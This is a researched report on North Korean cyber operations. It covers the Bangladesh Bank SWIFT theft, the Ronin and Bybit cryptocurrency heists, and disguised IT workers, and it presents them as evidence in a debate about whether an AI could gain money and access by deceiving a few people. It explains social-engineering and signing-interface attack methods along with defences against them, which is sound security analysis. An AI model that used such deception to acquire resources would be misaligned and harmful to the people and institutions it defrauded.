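# North Korean Cybertheft and Fake IT Workers: How Much Money and Access a Small Actor Can Gain by Deception

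## Who carries out these operations, and why does North Korea need the money?

North Korea, officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK), earns foreign currency through two kinds of covert online operation. State hackers steal from banks and cryptocurrency firms, while programmers using false or borrowed identities hold remote jobs at foreign companies and pass most of their wages to the state. The thefts have grown from $81 million at Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 to about $6.3 billion at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, a theft the FBI attributes to North Korea. Both operations usually begin by deceiving a few people, such as an engineer who has access to a system or a recruiter who checks applicants. The record is therefore relevant to a dispute about AI risk, over whether an AI could gain a great deal of money and access by deceiving only a few people.

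### Sanctions and hard currency

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, and by the end of 2017 it had passed ten sanctions resolutions. The early ones dealt mainly with arms and with listed people and companies. In 2016 and 2017 the Council extended sanctions to the wider economy. It banned exports of coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles, capped imports of refined oil, and told member states to prohibit joint ventures with North Korean partners. Member states must also freeze the assets of listed state bodies, so an ordinary bank transfer to Pyongyang is hard to arrange.

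North Korea has lost most of its legal exports but still has to pay for imports. Foreign suppliers do not take North Korean won, so its weapons programmes need dollars, yuan or another currency that sellers accept to buy anything abroad. Cryptocurrency helps because it can pass between parties without a bank. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven states, describes in *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) how North Korean officials use stablecoins (tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar) in deals for military equipment and for copper, which is used in munitions.

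The monitors say North Korea turned to cryptocurrency theft around 2017, when its economy was worsening, sanctions were tightening and the young cryptocurrency industry had weak security. *Beyond Lazarus* (Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya, 2026), a study by two security firms, reports that North Korea first used its hackers for espionage and sabotage, and that theft became an important source of revenue from about 2014. According to *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, from the think tank CSIS, the state also relied more on disguised IT workers as sanctions closed off older sources of currency.

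North Korea still earns money from some of its older sources. In 2017 the Security Council barred member states from letting North Koreans earn income on their territory, and gave them until 2019 to send home workers already there. Yet MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that labourers abroad earned the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The state keeps 80 to 90 per cent of their wages.

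Nobody outside North Korea can say precisely how much of this money is spent on missiles. The monitors base their case that it funds weapons partly on purchases like the copper deals, and partly on the fact that nearly all the units involved answer to bodies the UN has listed for their role in the weapons programmes.

A UN panel of experts monitored sanctions on North Korea until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2024. Eleven states set up a replacement that October, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), according to its *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*. They include the United States, South Korea and Japan, but not China or Russia. The team had help from private firms and reports checking its findings against several sources, but many of its footnotes cite only "MSMT Participating State information", which readers cannot check. Hou (2026) reports in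 *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* that North Korea rejects the team as a "ghost group".

### The hackers

Most of North Korea's hacking expertise sits in the Reconnaissance General Bureau, its main foreign intelligence agency. The state created the bureau in 2009 by merging several older intelligence organs, and it reports directly to Kim Jong Un. One of the monitoring states assesses that Kim probably has a direct line to the operational teams when an operation is important enough. (The bureau took a new name in 2026, the General Reconnaissance and Information Bureau. The old one is still far more familiar.)

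Inside it, MSMT counts at least seven distinct hacking teams. The table shows the six that matter most here.

| Team | Other names | Parent unit | Known for |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraderTraitor | Jade Sleet, UNC4899 | 110 Research Institute | The largest cryptocurrency thefts |
| CryptoCore | Sapphire Sleet, Alluring Pisces | 110 Research Institute | Cryptocurrency theft |
| Citrine Sleet | AppleJeus, Gleaming Pisces | 110 Research Institute | A fake trading application that carried malware |
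| Temp.Hermit | | 110 Research Institute | Sony Pictures (2014), Bangladesh Bank (2016), the WannaCry ransomware (2017) |
| Kimsuky | APT43 | 63 Research Center | Espionage against officials, journalists and researchers |
| Andariel | Onyx Sleet, APT45 | Office 970 | Theft of defence secrets, ransomware against US hospitals |

TraderTraitor and CryptoCore both come from a specialised team that the bureau set up in 2016 or 2017 to steal cryptocurrency, after other units had some success against banks. Security firms called that team APT38 or Bluenoroff, and now treat it as two groups.

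Most newspapers use the name "Lazarus Group", but it has no fixed meaning. The monitors apply it to the four teams under the 110 Research Institute. Clifford and colleagues divide what used to be called Lazarus into six groups. They add Moonstone Sleet, a team whose parent body the monitors list as unconfirmed, and Famous Chollima, their label for malicious activity by disguised workers. In loose public use, the name also includes Kimsuky and Andariel.

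The group names are confusing because analysts at security companies do not have North Korea's organisation chart. They have traces from their customers' machines, such as a piece of malware, a server address or a habit in how the intruders work, and they group similar traces and name the group. Analysts at another company, with other customers, group the traces differently and pick a name from their own scheme. Microsoft's names for North Korean groups all end in "Sleet", and those used by Palo Alto Networks end in "Pisces". TraderTraitor is the FBI's term.

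North Korea also keeps reorganising its agencies, which changes what the names refer to. Clifford and colleagues infer that this is deliberate, because agencies that compete for Kim's favour cannot build independent power, and because the changes complicate the work of foreign investigators and sanctions officials.

### The bodies that send out workers

Disguised workers come from a much wider set of institutions, several of which build or sell weapons. The Munitions Industry Department oversees the ballistic missile programme, and one of its branches has the most IT worker companies. The Ministry of Atomic Energy Industry runs teams in the Chinese cities of Shenyang and Dandong. The academy that develops missiles has sent workers to Laos, and an arms-trading bureau of the defence ministry has a front company with teams in Tanzania. Office 39, which manages money for the leadership, has a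 delegation in Dandong, and the two security ministries also run teams. A programmer's salary may therefore go to the same organisation that needs the imported parts.

It is less clear whether the IT workers are also hackers. MSMT presents workers and hackers as parts of one cyber programme, and cites workers who carried out malicious operations. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* objects that this blurs the difference between earning wages and stealing. Its best example is the blockchain game Munchables, from which suspected IT workers took about $62.5 million in 2024. They then struggled to move the coins to another network, which suggests that they could write the game's code but had little practice in laundering. The objection seems right to me about the workers' skills, but an employer with a disguised worker on its staff risks theft as well as funding North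 Korea through wages.

### How many people

The most recent estimate, from South Korean military intelligence, is that North Korea has about 8,400 hackers. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk reported it in July 2026 in 詹 (2026), *3年暴增108%！ 韓國軍方遭網攻次數創5年新高 「這國」正強化駭客能力…*. The report does not explain how the estimate was made, and the figure includes spies and saboteurs as well as thieves. The number who steal cryptocurrency must be smaller, but how much smaller is unknown.

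In October 2025, MSMT put the number of North Korean IT workers in China at 1,000 to 1,500, which it called the overwhelming majority, with smaller delegations in at least seven other countries. Other teams work from inside North Korea. Clifford and colleagues refer to "thousands" worldwide. MSMT's 2026 report on overseas labour gives a much larger range, 35,600 to 101,280, but that includes North Korean labourers of every kind, such as factory workers.

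Even on the higher estimates, then, the two operations together employ something like the staff of one mid-sized company.

### Wallets, keys and signatures

A cryptocurrency is a shared ledger that records how many coins belong to each address, a string of characters that works roughly like an account number. Thousands of computers keep copies of the ledger. A wallet holds a private key rather than the coins themselves. The key is a very large secret number that gives control over the coins at an address.

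To move coins, the owner's software writes a transaction ("send this amount from this address to that one") and signs it by combining it mathematically with the private key. Anyone can check that the resulting signature fits the transaction and the address, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the key. The computers that maintain the ledger check the signature and confirm that the coins are there to spend. They can't check who approved the transaction or whether that person understood what they were approving. A thief can therefore either get hold of the key or get its rightful holder to sign the wrong transaction.

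Exchanges and other firms that hold coins for customers protect their keys in several ways:

- A hot wallet keeps its key on a system connected to the internet. Payments are quick, and an intruder who takes over the system can make them too.
- A cold wallet keeps its key offline, often on a small dedicated device. Staff prepare a transaction on an ordinary computer, pass it to the device for signing, and send the signed result to the network. The key never touches the internet, but the transaction does come from a connected machine.
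- A multisignature wallet needs approval from several people, say three out of five, each with a separate key. One stolen key is then not enough. Deceiving three people at once, or tampering with something that all three rely on, still is.

An exchange pools many customers' coins in a fairly small number of wallets, so a few approvals can move a very large sum.

A bank that discovers a fraudulent transfer can ask the receiving bank to hold or return the money, and a court can order it to. A cryptocurrency ledger has no operator with that power. Once the network has accepted a transaction and added further records on top of it, most of those who run the network would have to agree to rewrite the ledger's history to undo it. The Ethereum network did this once, after a large theft in 2016, and the decision split the network in two. Victims can still hope that someone freezes the stolen funds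 later. The issuer of a stablecoin can usually block its tokens at a given address, and an exchange can hold coins sent to it, but coins that neither can freeze remain under the control of whoever has the key.

### Attribution and denial

Attribution is a judgement about who carried out an attack, based on several kinds of evidence. Investigators look at what the intruders left behind, such as malware that shares code with earlier samples or servers used in earlier attacks. They also trace the stolen cryptocurrency, which anyone can do on the public ledger, and look for addresses that also received coins from earlier thefts. Governments add intelligence, most of which they keep secret.

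Each of these can mislead. Other hackers can copy code, and a careful intruder leaves little of it behind. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, described a self-destruct mechanism that wiped the attackers' tools and traces as they went. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor hands stolen coins almost at once to Chinese launderers, so people who believe they are watching North Korea move the money are watching the launderers. If he is right, a familiar laundering pattern is weaker evidence about the thief than it seems, because a launderer can have more than one client.

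The FBI nonetheless stated without hedging on 31 October 2026 that North Korea "was responsible" for the theft, which had taken place on or about 29 October (quoted in Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The bureau also published a list of addresses, which lets outsiders follow the coins but does not by itself identify who holds the keys. The day before the FBI's statement, a financial-crime specialist at UK Finance, a trade body, told Newsweek that she believed North Korea was behind the theft. Such attributions carry some risk of circularity, because once one actor has a record of very large thefts, the next one looks like its work.

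I am most confident that North Korea steals cryptocurrency on a large scale. This is about as well established as anything in the field, because many governments and competing private firms have reached the same conclusion over a decade. I am less confident that it committed any particular theft, and less confident still about which team was responsible. MSMT allows for this uncertainty by counting only thefts that its member states can attribute "with a high degree of certainty", so it treats its 2024 total of $1.19 billion as a minimum. Criminal charges make more of the evidence public. The US Department of Justice charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, in 2018 over several attacks, but the case has not gone to trial.

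North Korea denies all of it. Its foreign ministry usually issues the denials, but on 3 November 2026 Kim Yo Jong, Kim Jong Un's sister, answered the FBI. The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader's sister blasts FBI's crypto theft probe as 'political provocation'* (2026) reports that a South Korean official described it as her first statement on hacking accusations and took it as a sign that Pyongyang was treating the matter seriously. Kim called the accusation a "grave political provocation". She noted that the US administration had announced plans to put confiscated cryptocurrency into a strategic reserve, and suggested that looking at who ends up with the recovered coins "may get a clue about who is behind the hacking incident". The plan gives Washington a possible motive, but it is not evidence about who took the coins. AsiaOne's *North Korea denies Binance accusation, refuses dialogue with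 Washington* (2026) reports that, in a statement that state media published the next day, she denied the theft and saw "no need" for dialogue with Washington.

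## How did the bank thefts work, and why did the hackers turn to cryptocurrency?

In February 2016, hackers tried to steal $951 million from the account that Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, holds at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They got away with $81 million. They had enough access to order all of the payments, but the money had to pass through several other banks, where staff stopped most of it.

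The hackers sent their payment orders over SWIFT, a messaging network that more than 11,000 financial institutions use. SWIFT carries instructions rather than money. When Bangladesh Bank wants to pay someone in dollars, it sends the New York Fed a message from its SWIFT system. The Fed checks that the message is authentic, debits the account and passes the payment to a correspondent bank (one that holds accounts for other banks), which forwards it towards the recipient. The check confirms which bank's system sent the message, but not that an authorised employee wrote it. An intruder who controls a bank's system can therefore send orders that look genuine, much as a thief with a private key can sign a valid cryptocurrency transfer.

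### A job application

FBI agent Nathan Shields set out the technical evidence in *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), the affidavit supporting the charges against Park Jin Hyok. The hackers were looking up Bangladeshi banks online by October 2014. On 29 January 2015 they sent ten emails to sixteen addresses at Bangladesh Bank, and on 23 February they sent two more to ten recipients there. The sender claimed to be looking for a job and linked to a CV. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file. By March the hackers had installed a backdoor, a program that let them return to the network.

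The deception reached at most 26 people and worked on about three. The hackers didn't tailor it to them, and in August they sent nearly the same text to staff at other banks in Bangladesh.

They then waited almost a year before stealing anything. White and Lee suggest in *The Lazarus heist* that they needed the time to arrange where the money would go. In May 2015 accomplices used fake driving licences to open four accounts at a Manila branch of the Philippine bank RCBC. The four applicants gave the same job title and salary, supposedly at different companies, but nobody at the branch seems to have noticed. Each account held $500 until the theft.

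The hackers reached Bangladesh Bank's main SWIFT system on 29 January 2016. In one login attempt they used the name of a South American currency exchange. Shields thinks they made this mistake because they were breaking into both places at once. A police forensic specialist told the Reuters reporters Das and Spicer that the bank had no firewall and had connected its SWIFT computers with second-hand $10 switches.

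### Thirty-five payment orders

Shortly before nine in the evening on Thursday 4 February, Dhaka time, the hackers began sending payment orders to the New York Fed, where it was still morning. They sent 35 in about four hours. The Fed rejected all of them because they did not name the correspondent banks for the next step. The hackers corrected the format and sent them again, and five, totaling $101 million, went through automatically.

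The orders were strange in other ways. Das and Spicer found that Bangladesh Bank had sent the Fed 285 payment orders in the eight months to January, fewer than two per working day, and that none had been to an individual. Most of the new orders were to individuals. A credit card company's software can detect an unusual pattern as it happens, but the New York Fed usually reviewed payments the next day.

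The hackers had chosen a date that made it hard for the banks to respond quickly. Bangladesh's weekend is Friday and Saturday. Fed staff queried twelve of the orders at the end of Thursday, when it was nearly 4 a.m. on Friday in Dhaka, and sent further questions on Friday. Bangladesh Bank's system normally printed incoming SWIFT messages, but the hackers had disabled the printer, and the duty manager took this for an ordinary fault. Staff got the messages printed at about 12:30 p.m. on Saturday. They emailed, phoned and faxed the Fed, but the contacts they used were staffed only on weekdays. Monday was then a public holiday in the Philippines for the Lunar New Year.

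A coincidence is usually credited with stopping the other thirty orders. The RCBC branch was in Jupiter Street, and "Jupiter" was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. White and Lee repeat the account that the US congresswoman Carolyn Maloney heard from the Fed, in which the word held the payments up. But Das and Spicer report that four of the five orders the Fed had already paid also contained "Jupiter", so the word cannot have been a reliable automatic barrier. It seems instead to have prompted staff to look at the orders by hand, and the orders were obviously odd. Staff had already questioned a dozen because the recipients were individuals, so they might have caught some of the rest without the coincidence. Maloney wanted to know why the Fed paid five orders and not the others, and neither account really settles it.

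The fifth payment, for $20 million, was made out to a Sri Lankan charity, but the hackers misspelled "Foundation" in its name as "Fundation". According to ISACA's *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist*, the Sri Lankan bank Pan Asia thought the sum was too large for the country and referred the payment to Deutsche Bank, an intermediary, which stopped it because of the misspelling. Bangladesh Bank got that money back.

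| | Orders | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by the hackers | 35 | $951 million |
| Stopped at the New York Fed | 30 | $850 million |
| Paid, then returned from Sri Lanka | 1 | $20 million |
| Paid to the accounts in Manila | 4 | $81 million |
| Later recovered in the Philippines | | about $15 million |

### Out through the casinos

Most of the $81 million was still in the RCBC accounts when Bangladesh Bank asked for it back, according to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*, which draws on testimony to the Philippine Senate. Someone withdrew $22.7 million on Friday afternoon. Late on Monday, Bangladesh Bank sent SWIFT messages asking RCBC to freeze the rest. RCBC officials said the messages were wrongly formatted and not marked urgent, so they went unread for most of Tuesday. Nearly $58 million left the accounts that morning, and $68,305 remained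 when RCBC froze them that evening.

The money went through a remittance company and then into Manila's casinos. White and Lee report that about $50 million went to two casinos, the Solaire and the Midas, and that a Senate committee traced the other $31 million to a man who is thought to have left on a private jet. Accomplices gambled the casino money in private rooms for weeks. Once they had turned the money into chips and back into cash, investigators could hardly connect it to a bank account, and Philippine money-laundering law did not yet cover casinos. Fortune (2017) reported that the men who ran the gambling left the country without a trace. Investigators believe most of the money went on to Macau and then to North Korea, though it is unclear how much arrived.

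The main recovery came from Kim Wong, who organised gambling trips. Wong handed over $4.6 million and 450 million pesos in cash, according to the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (2020), and denied knowing that the money was stolen. The Philippine justice department dismissed the case against him for lack of proof. Estimates of the total recovered range from $15 million to $18 million. The Daily Observer, a Dhaka newspaper, put the amount still missing at about $66.4 million in August 2026.

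Bangladesh is still trying to recover the money. It sued in New York in 2019, and a Dhaka court ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC, as reported in The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025). Bangladeshi police have drafted charges against 64 people and institutions, including the central bank's governor at the time of the theft, according to The Financial Express' *CID submits draft chargesheet naming 64 individuals, entities* (2026). But in November 2026 the court postponed the deadline for the investigators' report for the hundredth time, according to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 (2026).

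Within weeks of the theft, SWIFT managers hinted that someone inside Bangladesh Bank had helped the hackers. A government panel also said it suspected some insider involvement but gave no details. Shields's evidence explains how the hackers got in without an insider, though it doesn't rule one out. They certainly needed willing helpers in Manila. They reached the payment system by deceiving about three people, but to get the money out they needed people to open accounts and carry cash, and rooms full of gamblers.

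### The other banks

Bangladesh Bank was one of many targets. The same hackers sent false SWIFT messages from a Vietnamese bank in December 2015, and they broke into a Philippine bank but failed to transfer any money. In 2016 they took about $100 million from an African bank and sent it to accounts in several Asian countries. The receiving banks returned all of it when the African bank asked. Shields links these cases partly through the hackers' tools. For example, they installed a backdoor at the African bank with the same long, unpublished password they had used at Bangladesh Bank.

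Similar orders had already taken money from Ecuador's Banco del Austro in early 2015, but US prosecutors did not list Ecuador among the countries where North Korea had attacked banks through SWIFT. *3 North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme to Commit Cyber-attacks*, a 2021 announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, gives that list and puts the attempted thefts between 2015 and 2019 at more than $1.2 billion.

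That figure can mislead because it counts what the hackers tried to steal. Bangladesh Bank and the African bank alone would account for about $1.05 billion of it, and the hackers kept at most $81 million of that, or roughly 8 per cent.

SWIFT meanwhile made security controls mandatory for its users and began to check that they complied. In September 2016 it disclosed three more attacks. In two, the hackers sent orders that the receiving banks found suspicious. In the third, updated SWIFT software helped the bank detect the intruders before they could send any orders.

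### Ronin

The hackers kept robbing banks after they began stealing cryptocurrency. US prosecutors describe thefts of $75 million from a Slovenian cryptocurrency company in December 2017 and $24.9 million from an Indonesian one in September 2018. The hackers also took $6.1 million from a Pakistani bank through cash machines in October 2018 and robbed a bank in Malta in February 2019. Cryptocurrency seems to have started as a sideline and gradually become their main business. The Ronin theft of March 2022 was much larger than these earlier thefts.

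Ronin is a blockchain (a shared ledger) that the company Sky Mavis built for its online game *Axie Infinity*. Players moved coins onto it through a "bridge", where they deposited ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, or a stablecoin and received matching tokens to use in the game. The bridge held all the deposits in one pool, and each withdrawal needed approval from five of nine "validators", computers that each had their own key.

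The Block's *How a fake job offer took down the world's most popular crypto game* describes how the theft began, citing two people with direct knowledge of it. People posing as recruiters approached Sky Mavis staff on LinkedIn. A senior engineer went through several rounds of interviews for a company that did not exist and received a very generous offer as a PDF. Opening the file let spyware into Sky Mavis's systems. Sky Mavis has not confirmed the job offer, but its post-mortem, Ronin's *Back to Building*, says hackers compromised one employee through targeted phishing.

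That employee's access led the hackers to four validators, all run by Sky Mavis. The fifth they needed belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation that supports the game. In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so anyone who controlled Sky Mavis's systems could still get the DAO's signature and, with it, all five approvals.

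On 23 March the hackers took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of the dollar stablecoin USDC in two transactions. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and discovered the theft six days later, when a user could not withdraw funds (Fortune 2022). The Block puts the loss at $540 million, while Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers 'Made Some Trade-offs' That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* puts it at $625 million. The figures differ mostly because the price of ether rose between the theft and its discovery. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group. Sky Mavis promised to repay its users, partly with money from a $150 million funding round that Binance led.

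### Why cryptocurrency was the better target

No public North Korean document explains why the hackers turned to cryptocurrency, so the reasons are inferred from their targets. The clearest is that a bank transfer depends on other people, who can stop it. An order from Bangladesh Bank went to the New York Fed, to a correspondent bank, to the recipient's bank and then to whoever would turn the balance into cash. Staff at two of those stages stopped $870 million. At Ronin, nobody outside the nine validators had to approve a transfer, and the hackers already controlled five of them.

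Reversibility matters too, although banks don't always recover stolen money and stolen cryptocurrency is sometimes recovered. The African bank recovered everything, but Bangladesh Bank recovered less than a fifth of what reached Manila, because the money left the banking system before anyone read the request to freeze it. US authorities seized about $1.9 million of the $11.8 million in cryptocurrency that hackers took from a New York company in 2020, after it had reached two exchanges. A bank's customer, however, can hope to have stolen money frozen anywhere along its route through the banking system. Days after the Ronin theft was discovered, Blockworks reported, more than 170,000 of the stolen ether were still in the thief's wallet, where nobody could freeze them.

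The hackers also had to time bank thefts around days when banks were closed. They used a weekend in Dhaka, another in New York and a holiday in Manila to gain a few days. A cryptocurrency network runs at all hours, and a transfer is usually final within minutes. The Ronin theft went unnoticed for six days without the help of a holiday.

The amount of money available to steal probably mattered less at first. Bangladesh Bank's account in New York held close to $1 billion, far more than the hackers took in any of the early cryptocurrency thefts that prosecutors describe. Then cryptocurrency prices rose, and young companies came to hold sums once found in central banks, such as the more than half a billion dollars that Sky Mavis, a games developer, was safeguarding.

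Bangladesh Bank's own security was at least as bad as that of the cryptocurrency firm Sky Mavis, but the institutions around it were better defended, and the banking network tightened its rules for everyone after 2016. It seems likely that the hackers were both driven away from banks and drawn to a better target. The dates alone can't separate these causes, because cryptocurrency prices took off in 2017, around the time the rules changed.

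In response, Sky Mavis said it would require approval from eight of its nine validators, and it planned to add many more validators. But extra approvals help only if they are independent of one another, and by 2024 the hackers had found ways to exploit the suppliers that exchanges relied on to prepare and approve transfers. In May that year, the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin lost about $308 million. According to the FBI and Japanese police, a TraderTraitor hacker posing as a recruiter had deceived an employee of Ginco, which made DMM's wallet software, and the hackers probably used the access they gained to alter a genuine transfer request from DMM's staff.

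Two months later the Indian exchange WazirX lost about $235 million from a multisignature wallet it operated with a custody firm, Liminal. WazirX said its staff had seen one transaction on Liminal's interface and signed another. Liminal denied that its systems were to blame. The United States, Japan and South Korea attributed both thefts to North Korea. In 2025 the hackers again went through a supplier to steal $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit.

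## How was $1.5 billion taken from Bybit in 2025?

Bybit, an exchange in Dubai, was by some estimates the second-largest in the world and held as much as $20 billion for its customers. It kept a large amount of ether in a cold multisignature wallet, and at least three authorised people had to approve any payment from it. On 21 February 2025 three executives approved what they took to be a routine transfer, and hackers emptied the wallet. This was the largest known cryptocurrency theft until October 2026, when hackers took more than four times as much from Binance.

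The hackers stole the money by altering a website run by Safe, a company whose free software many cryptocurrency firms use to run multisignature wallets. As far as investigators could tell, they never entered Bybit's own systems or held its keys. A Safe wallet is a program on the Ethereum network that holds coins and releases them once enough authorised people have signed. On the website, one signer proposes a payment and the others review and approve it.

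### One developer's laptop

Safe hired Mandiant, Google's security-investigation firm, to find out what had happened. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) summarises the findings. On 4 February a Safe developer downloaded a software project onto a Mac laptop. The project looked like a stock-investment simulator, but it connected to an internet address registered two days earlier and gave the hackers control of the laptop.

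It is less certain how they persuaded the developer to download it, partly because they later deleted their malware and the laptop's command history. Safe thought they had probably used social engineering. TraderTraitor hackers had previously contacted developers on Telegram and asked for help fixing a similar project. MSMT thinks the hackers probably posed as recruiters and sent the code as a pre-employment test, as they had done with the Ginco employee before the DMM Bitcoin theft.

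The developer was one of very few people at Safe with high-level access to its account at Amazon Web Services, the cloud service that hosted the website. Logging in required a second proof of identity, but the hackers avoided this step by taking over sessions the developer had already opened. To do so, they used the temporary tokens that a cloud service issues so that users don't have to keep proving their identity. They also kept to the developer's working hours, which, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, hid them until the theft.

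One of the monitoring states told MSMT that a TraderTraitor hacker had examined the address of Bybit's wallet earlier in the month. At least one other North Korean team had also looked for ways to manipulate Safe's website. That team may have helped with the theft or simply noticed the same weakness.

### The altered page

Around 18 February, the hackers placed a small program of their own on the Ethereum network, according to *ByBit Billion Dollar Hack Smart Contracts Forensics Timeline* (Fang and Werlau, 2025). The next day they replaced a script on Safe's website. Visitors' browsers downloaded and ran this code, which controlled what signers saw and what the page sent to their signing devices.

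The security firm Sygnia, which investigated for Bybit, found that the new script worked abnormally for only two wallet addresses. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that one was Bybit's and the other probably belonged to the hackers, who may have used it to rehearse. Safe's other customers got the normal service, which probably explains why nobody raised an alarm for two days.

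On 21 February Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was at home in Singapore when he received a link from Safe to approve a transfer of ether. Exchanges regularly move funds from their cold (offline) wallets to the ones they use for daily payments. Zhou and two other executives had to sign, according to a New York Times report that the Oman Observer reprinted as *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025).

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out from a public copy of the script what happened at each approval:

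1. The script recognised Bybit's wallet and saved a copy of the genuine transfer.
2. It sent a different transaction to the signer's device.
3. The signer approved it, and the device produced a valid signature for the substitute.
4. The script attached that signature to the saved copy, so the next signer saw an ordinary transfer on the page.

Once the hackers had three signatures, they submitted the substitute transaction to the network themselves, since a Safe wallet accepts a properly signed transaction from anyone. Two minutes after it went through, they put a clean script back on the website. But browsers keep copies of the files they load, and Sygnia found the altered script on every machine used in the signing.

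Early explanations were partly wrong. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that the hackers had compromised several signers' devices. Sygnia's findings replaced that account five days later. Safe confirmed that the attack had started on its developer's machine, but said the hackers had not compromised its "frontend", the part of the software that users see. That may have been true of the code Safe kept on file, but the hackers had compromised the page that Bybit's executives loaded.

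### What they signed away

A Safe wallet consists of two programs. The first holds the coins and a pointer to the second, which contains the rules, such as how many signatures a payment needs. Bybit's three signers thought they were approving a payment, but the substitute transaction ran a small program that changed the pointer, so the wallet took its rules from the hackers' own code. The transaction itself moved no coins, but the hackers could then send them anywhere without Bybit's approval.

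The wallet worked as designed, and Hacken's *Bybit Hack Investigation* found no flaw in its code. Safe lets owners run outside programs from their wallets, which some of them need, but Bybit mostly needed to send coins. Rivas and colleagues argue that a simpler wallet built for sending coins could have left out the function that the hackers abused.

About half an hour after Zhou signed, Bybit's chief financial officer phoned him. "All of the ethereum is gone," the officer said.

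The hackers took 401,347 ether and tokens that represent ether deposited elsewhere to earn a return. CriptoNoticias valued the ether at about $1 billion, so the tokens were probably worth about $400 million. Published totals range from $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion, and MSMT's table gives $1.46 billion. Even the lowest total exceeds MSMT's minimum estimate of all the cryptocurrency North Korea stole in 2024.

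On 26 February the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) named TraderTraitor and listed addresses that had held the stolen coins. Safe and Mandiant attributed the intrusion to the same group, and the online investigator ZachXBT linked the theft to Lazarus by tracing the coins. This is one of the better-supported attributions because the evidence from the intrusion agrees with the evidence from the coins. Bybit has since sued North Korea in a US court. Bybit (2026) reports that the judge found the company likely to succeed when freezing some of the stolen assets, though that finding is provisional.

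### Three approvals and one display

The extra approvals help most when the signers' mistakes are independent. Suppose each of three signers has a one-in-ten chance of approving a bad transaction, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all three approve it is one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose all three trust the same web page, and hackers have a one-in-ten chance of altering it convincingly. If the hackers succeed, they fool every signer at once, so the risk is one in ten no matter how many signers trust that page.

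Bybit's signers were honest and had separate keys, but they all relied on Safe's website to show them what they were signing. The second and third approvals therefore gave almost no further evidence that the transaction was legitimate.

Software could have caught a mismatch between the transfer details that reached Safe's server and the attached signature, which was for the substitute transfer. Safe appears to have added a check for this after the theft, according to Rivas and colleagues. The check would have blocked this version of the attack, but hackers who controlled the page could have shown the signers a false transfer in some other way.

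Two warnings in July 2024 gave Bybit and Safe about seven months to prepare for a similar attack. After the WazirX theft that month, investigators found no sign of tampering on the exchange's three signing devices, MSMT reports. Outside researchers suspect that WazirX's staff, like Bybit's, had unknowingly approved a change to the wallet's program. Check Point Research also published evidence that month that attackers were manipulating legitimate transactions made through Safe, according to its report *The Bybit Incident*.

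### Counting the people and the systems

| | Number | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| People deceived | 4 | A Safe developer, who ran the hackers' code, and three Bybit executives, who approved the substitute transaction |
| Systems altered | 3 | The developer's laptop, the script on Safe's website, and the program controlling Bybit's cold wallet |
| Bybit computer systems found compromised | 0 | |

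The last row comes from an interim report by Bybit, which had an interest in blaming its supplier, Safe. Safe had reason to avoid blame, but it confirmed that the attack began in its own systems.

Of the people deceived, probably only the developer had any contact with the hackers. The hackers didn't have to win the executives' trust, because the executives already trusted Safe's website and were expecting to approve a transfer. The theft required one successful deception through personal contact, and the rest was technical work. That doesn't include failed attempts, and it isn't known how many other people at Safe the hackers approached.

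### What an independent device would have shown

The executives did have a second display. According to Zhou's account on the day, they signed with a Ledger, an offline signing device that has its own screen. The altered script could change the web page but not that screen. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed how the two transactions would look in other wallet software and on a Trezor, a similar device. These are the fields that differed:

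| Field | An ordinary ether transfer | The substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | One of Bybit's own wallets | The hackers' program |
| Amount of ether | The sum to be moved | Zero |
| Attached instructions | None | A long string of code |
| Type of operation | Normal payment | Run an outside program with power over the wallet |

A signer who compared the destination with a trusted list, or noticed that a large transfer appeared to send nothing, would have had good reason to stop. But devices that show these details display addresses and code as long strings of letters and digits, and the type of operation as 0 or 1. Bybit had also made a genuine token transfer on 14 January that used the same unusual type of operation, so even a careful signer might have thought it normal. Some devices can't display these fields, so users have to sign without seeing them. Rivas and colleagues did not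 establish which kind of display Bybit's signers had.

An expert interviewed for Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. The criticism is fair, but a procedure that depends on busy executives reading machine code late in the evening is likely to fail eventually. A better safeguard would be a program, independent of Safe's website, that decodes each transaction and rejects any destination not on an approved list. Rivas and colleagues suggest a similar internal service. It would have to act before the last signature, because after that the hackers could submit the transaction without Bybit's help.

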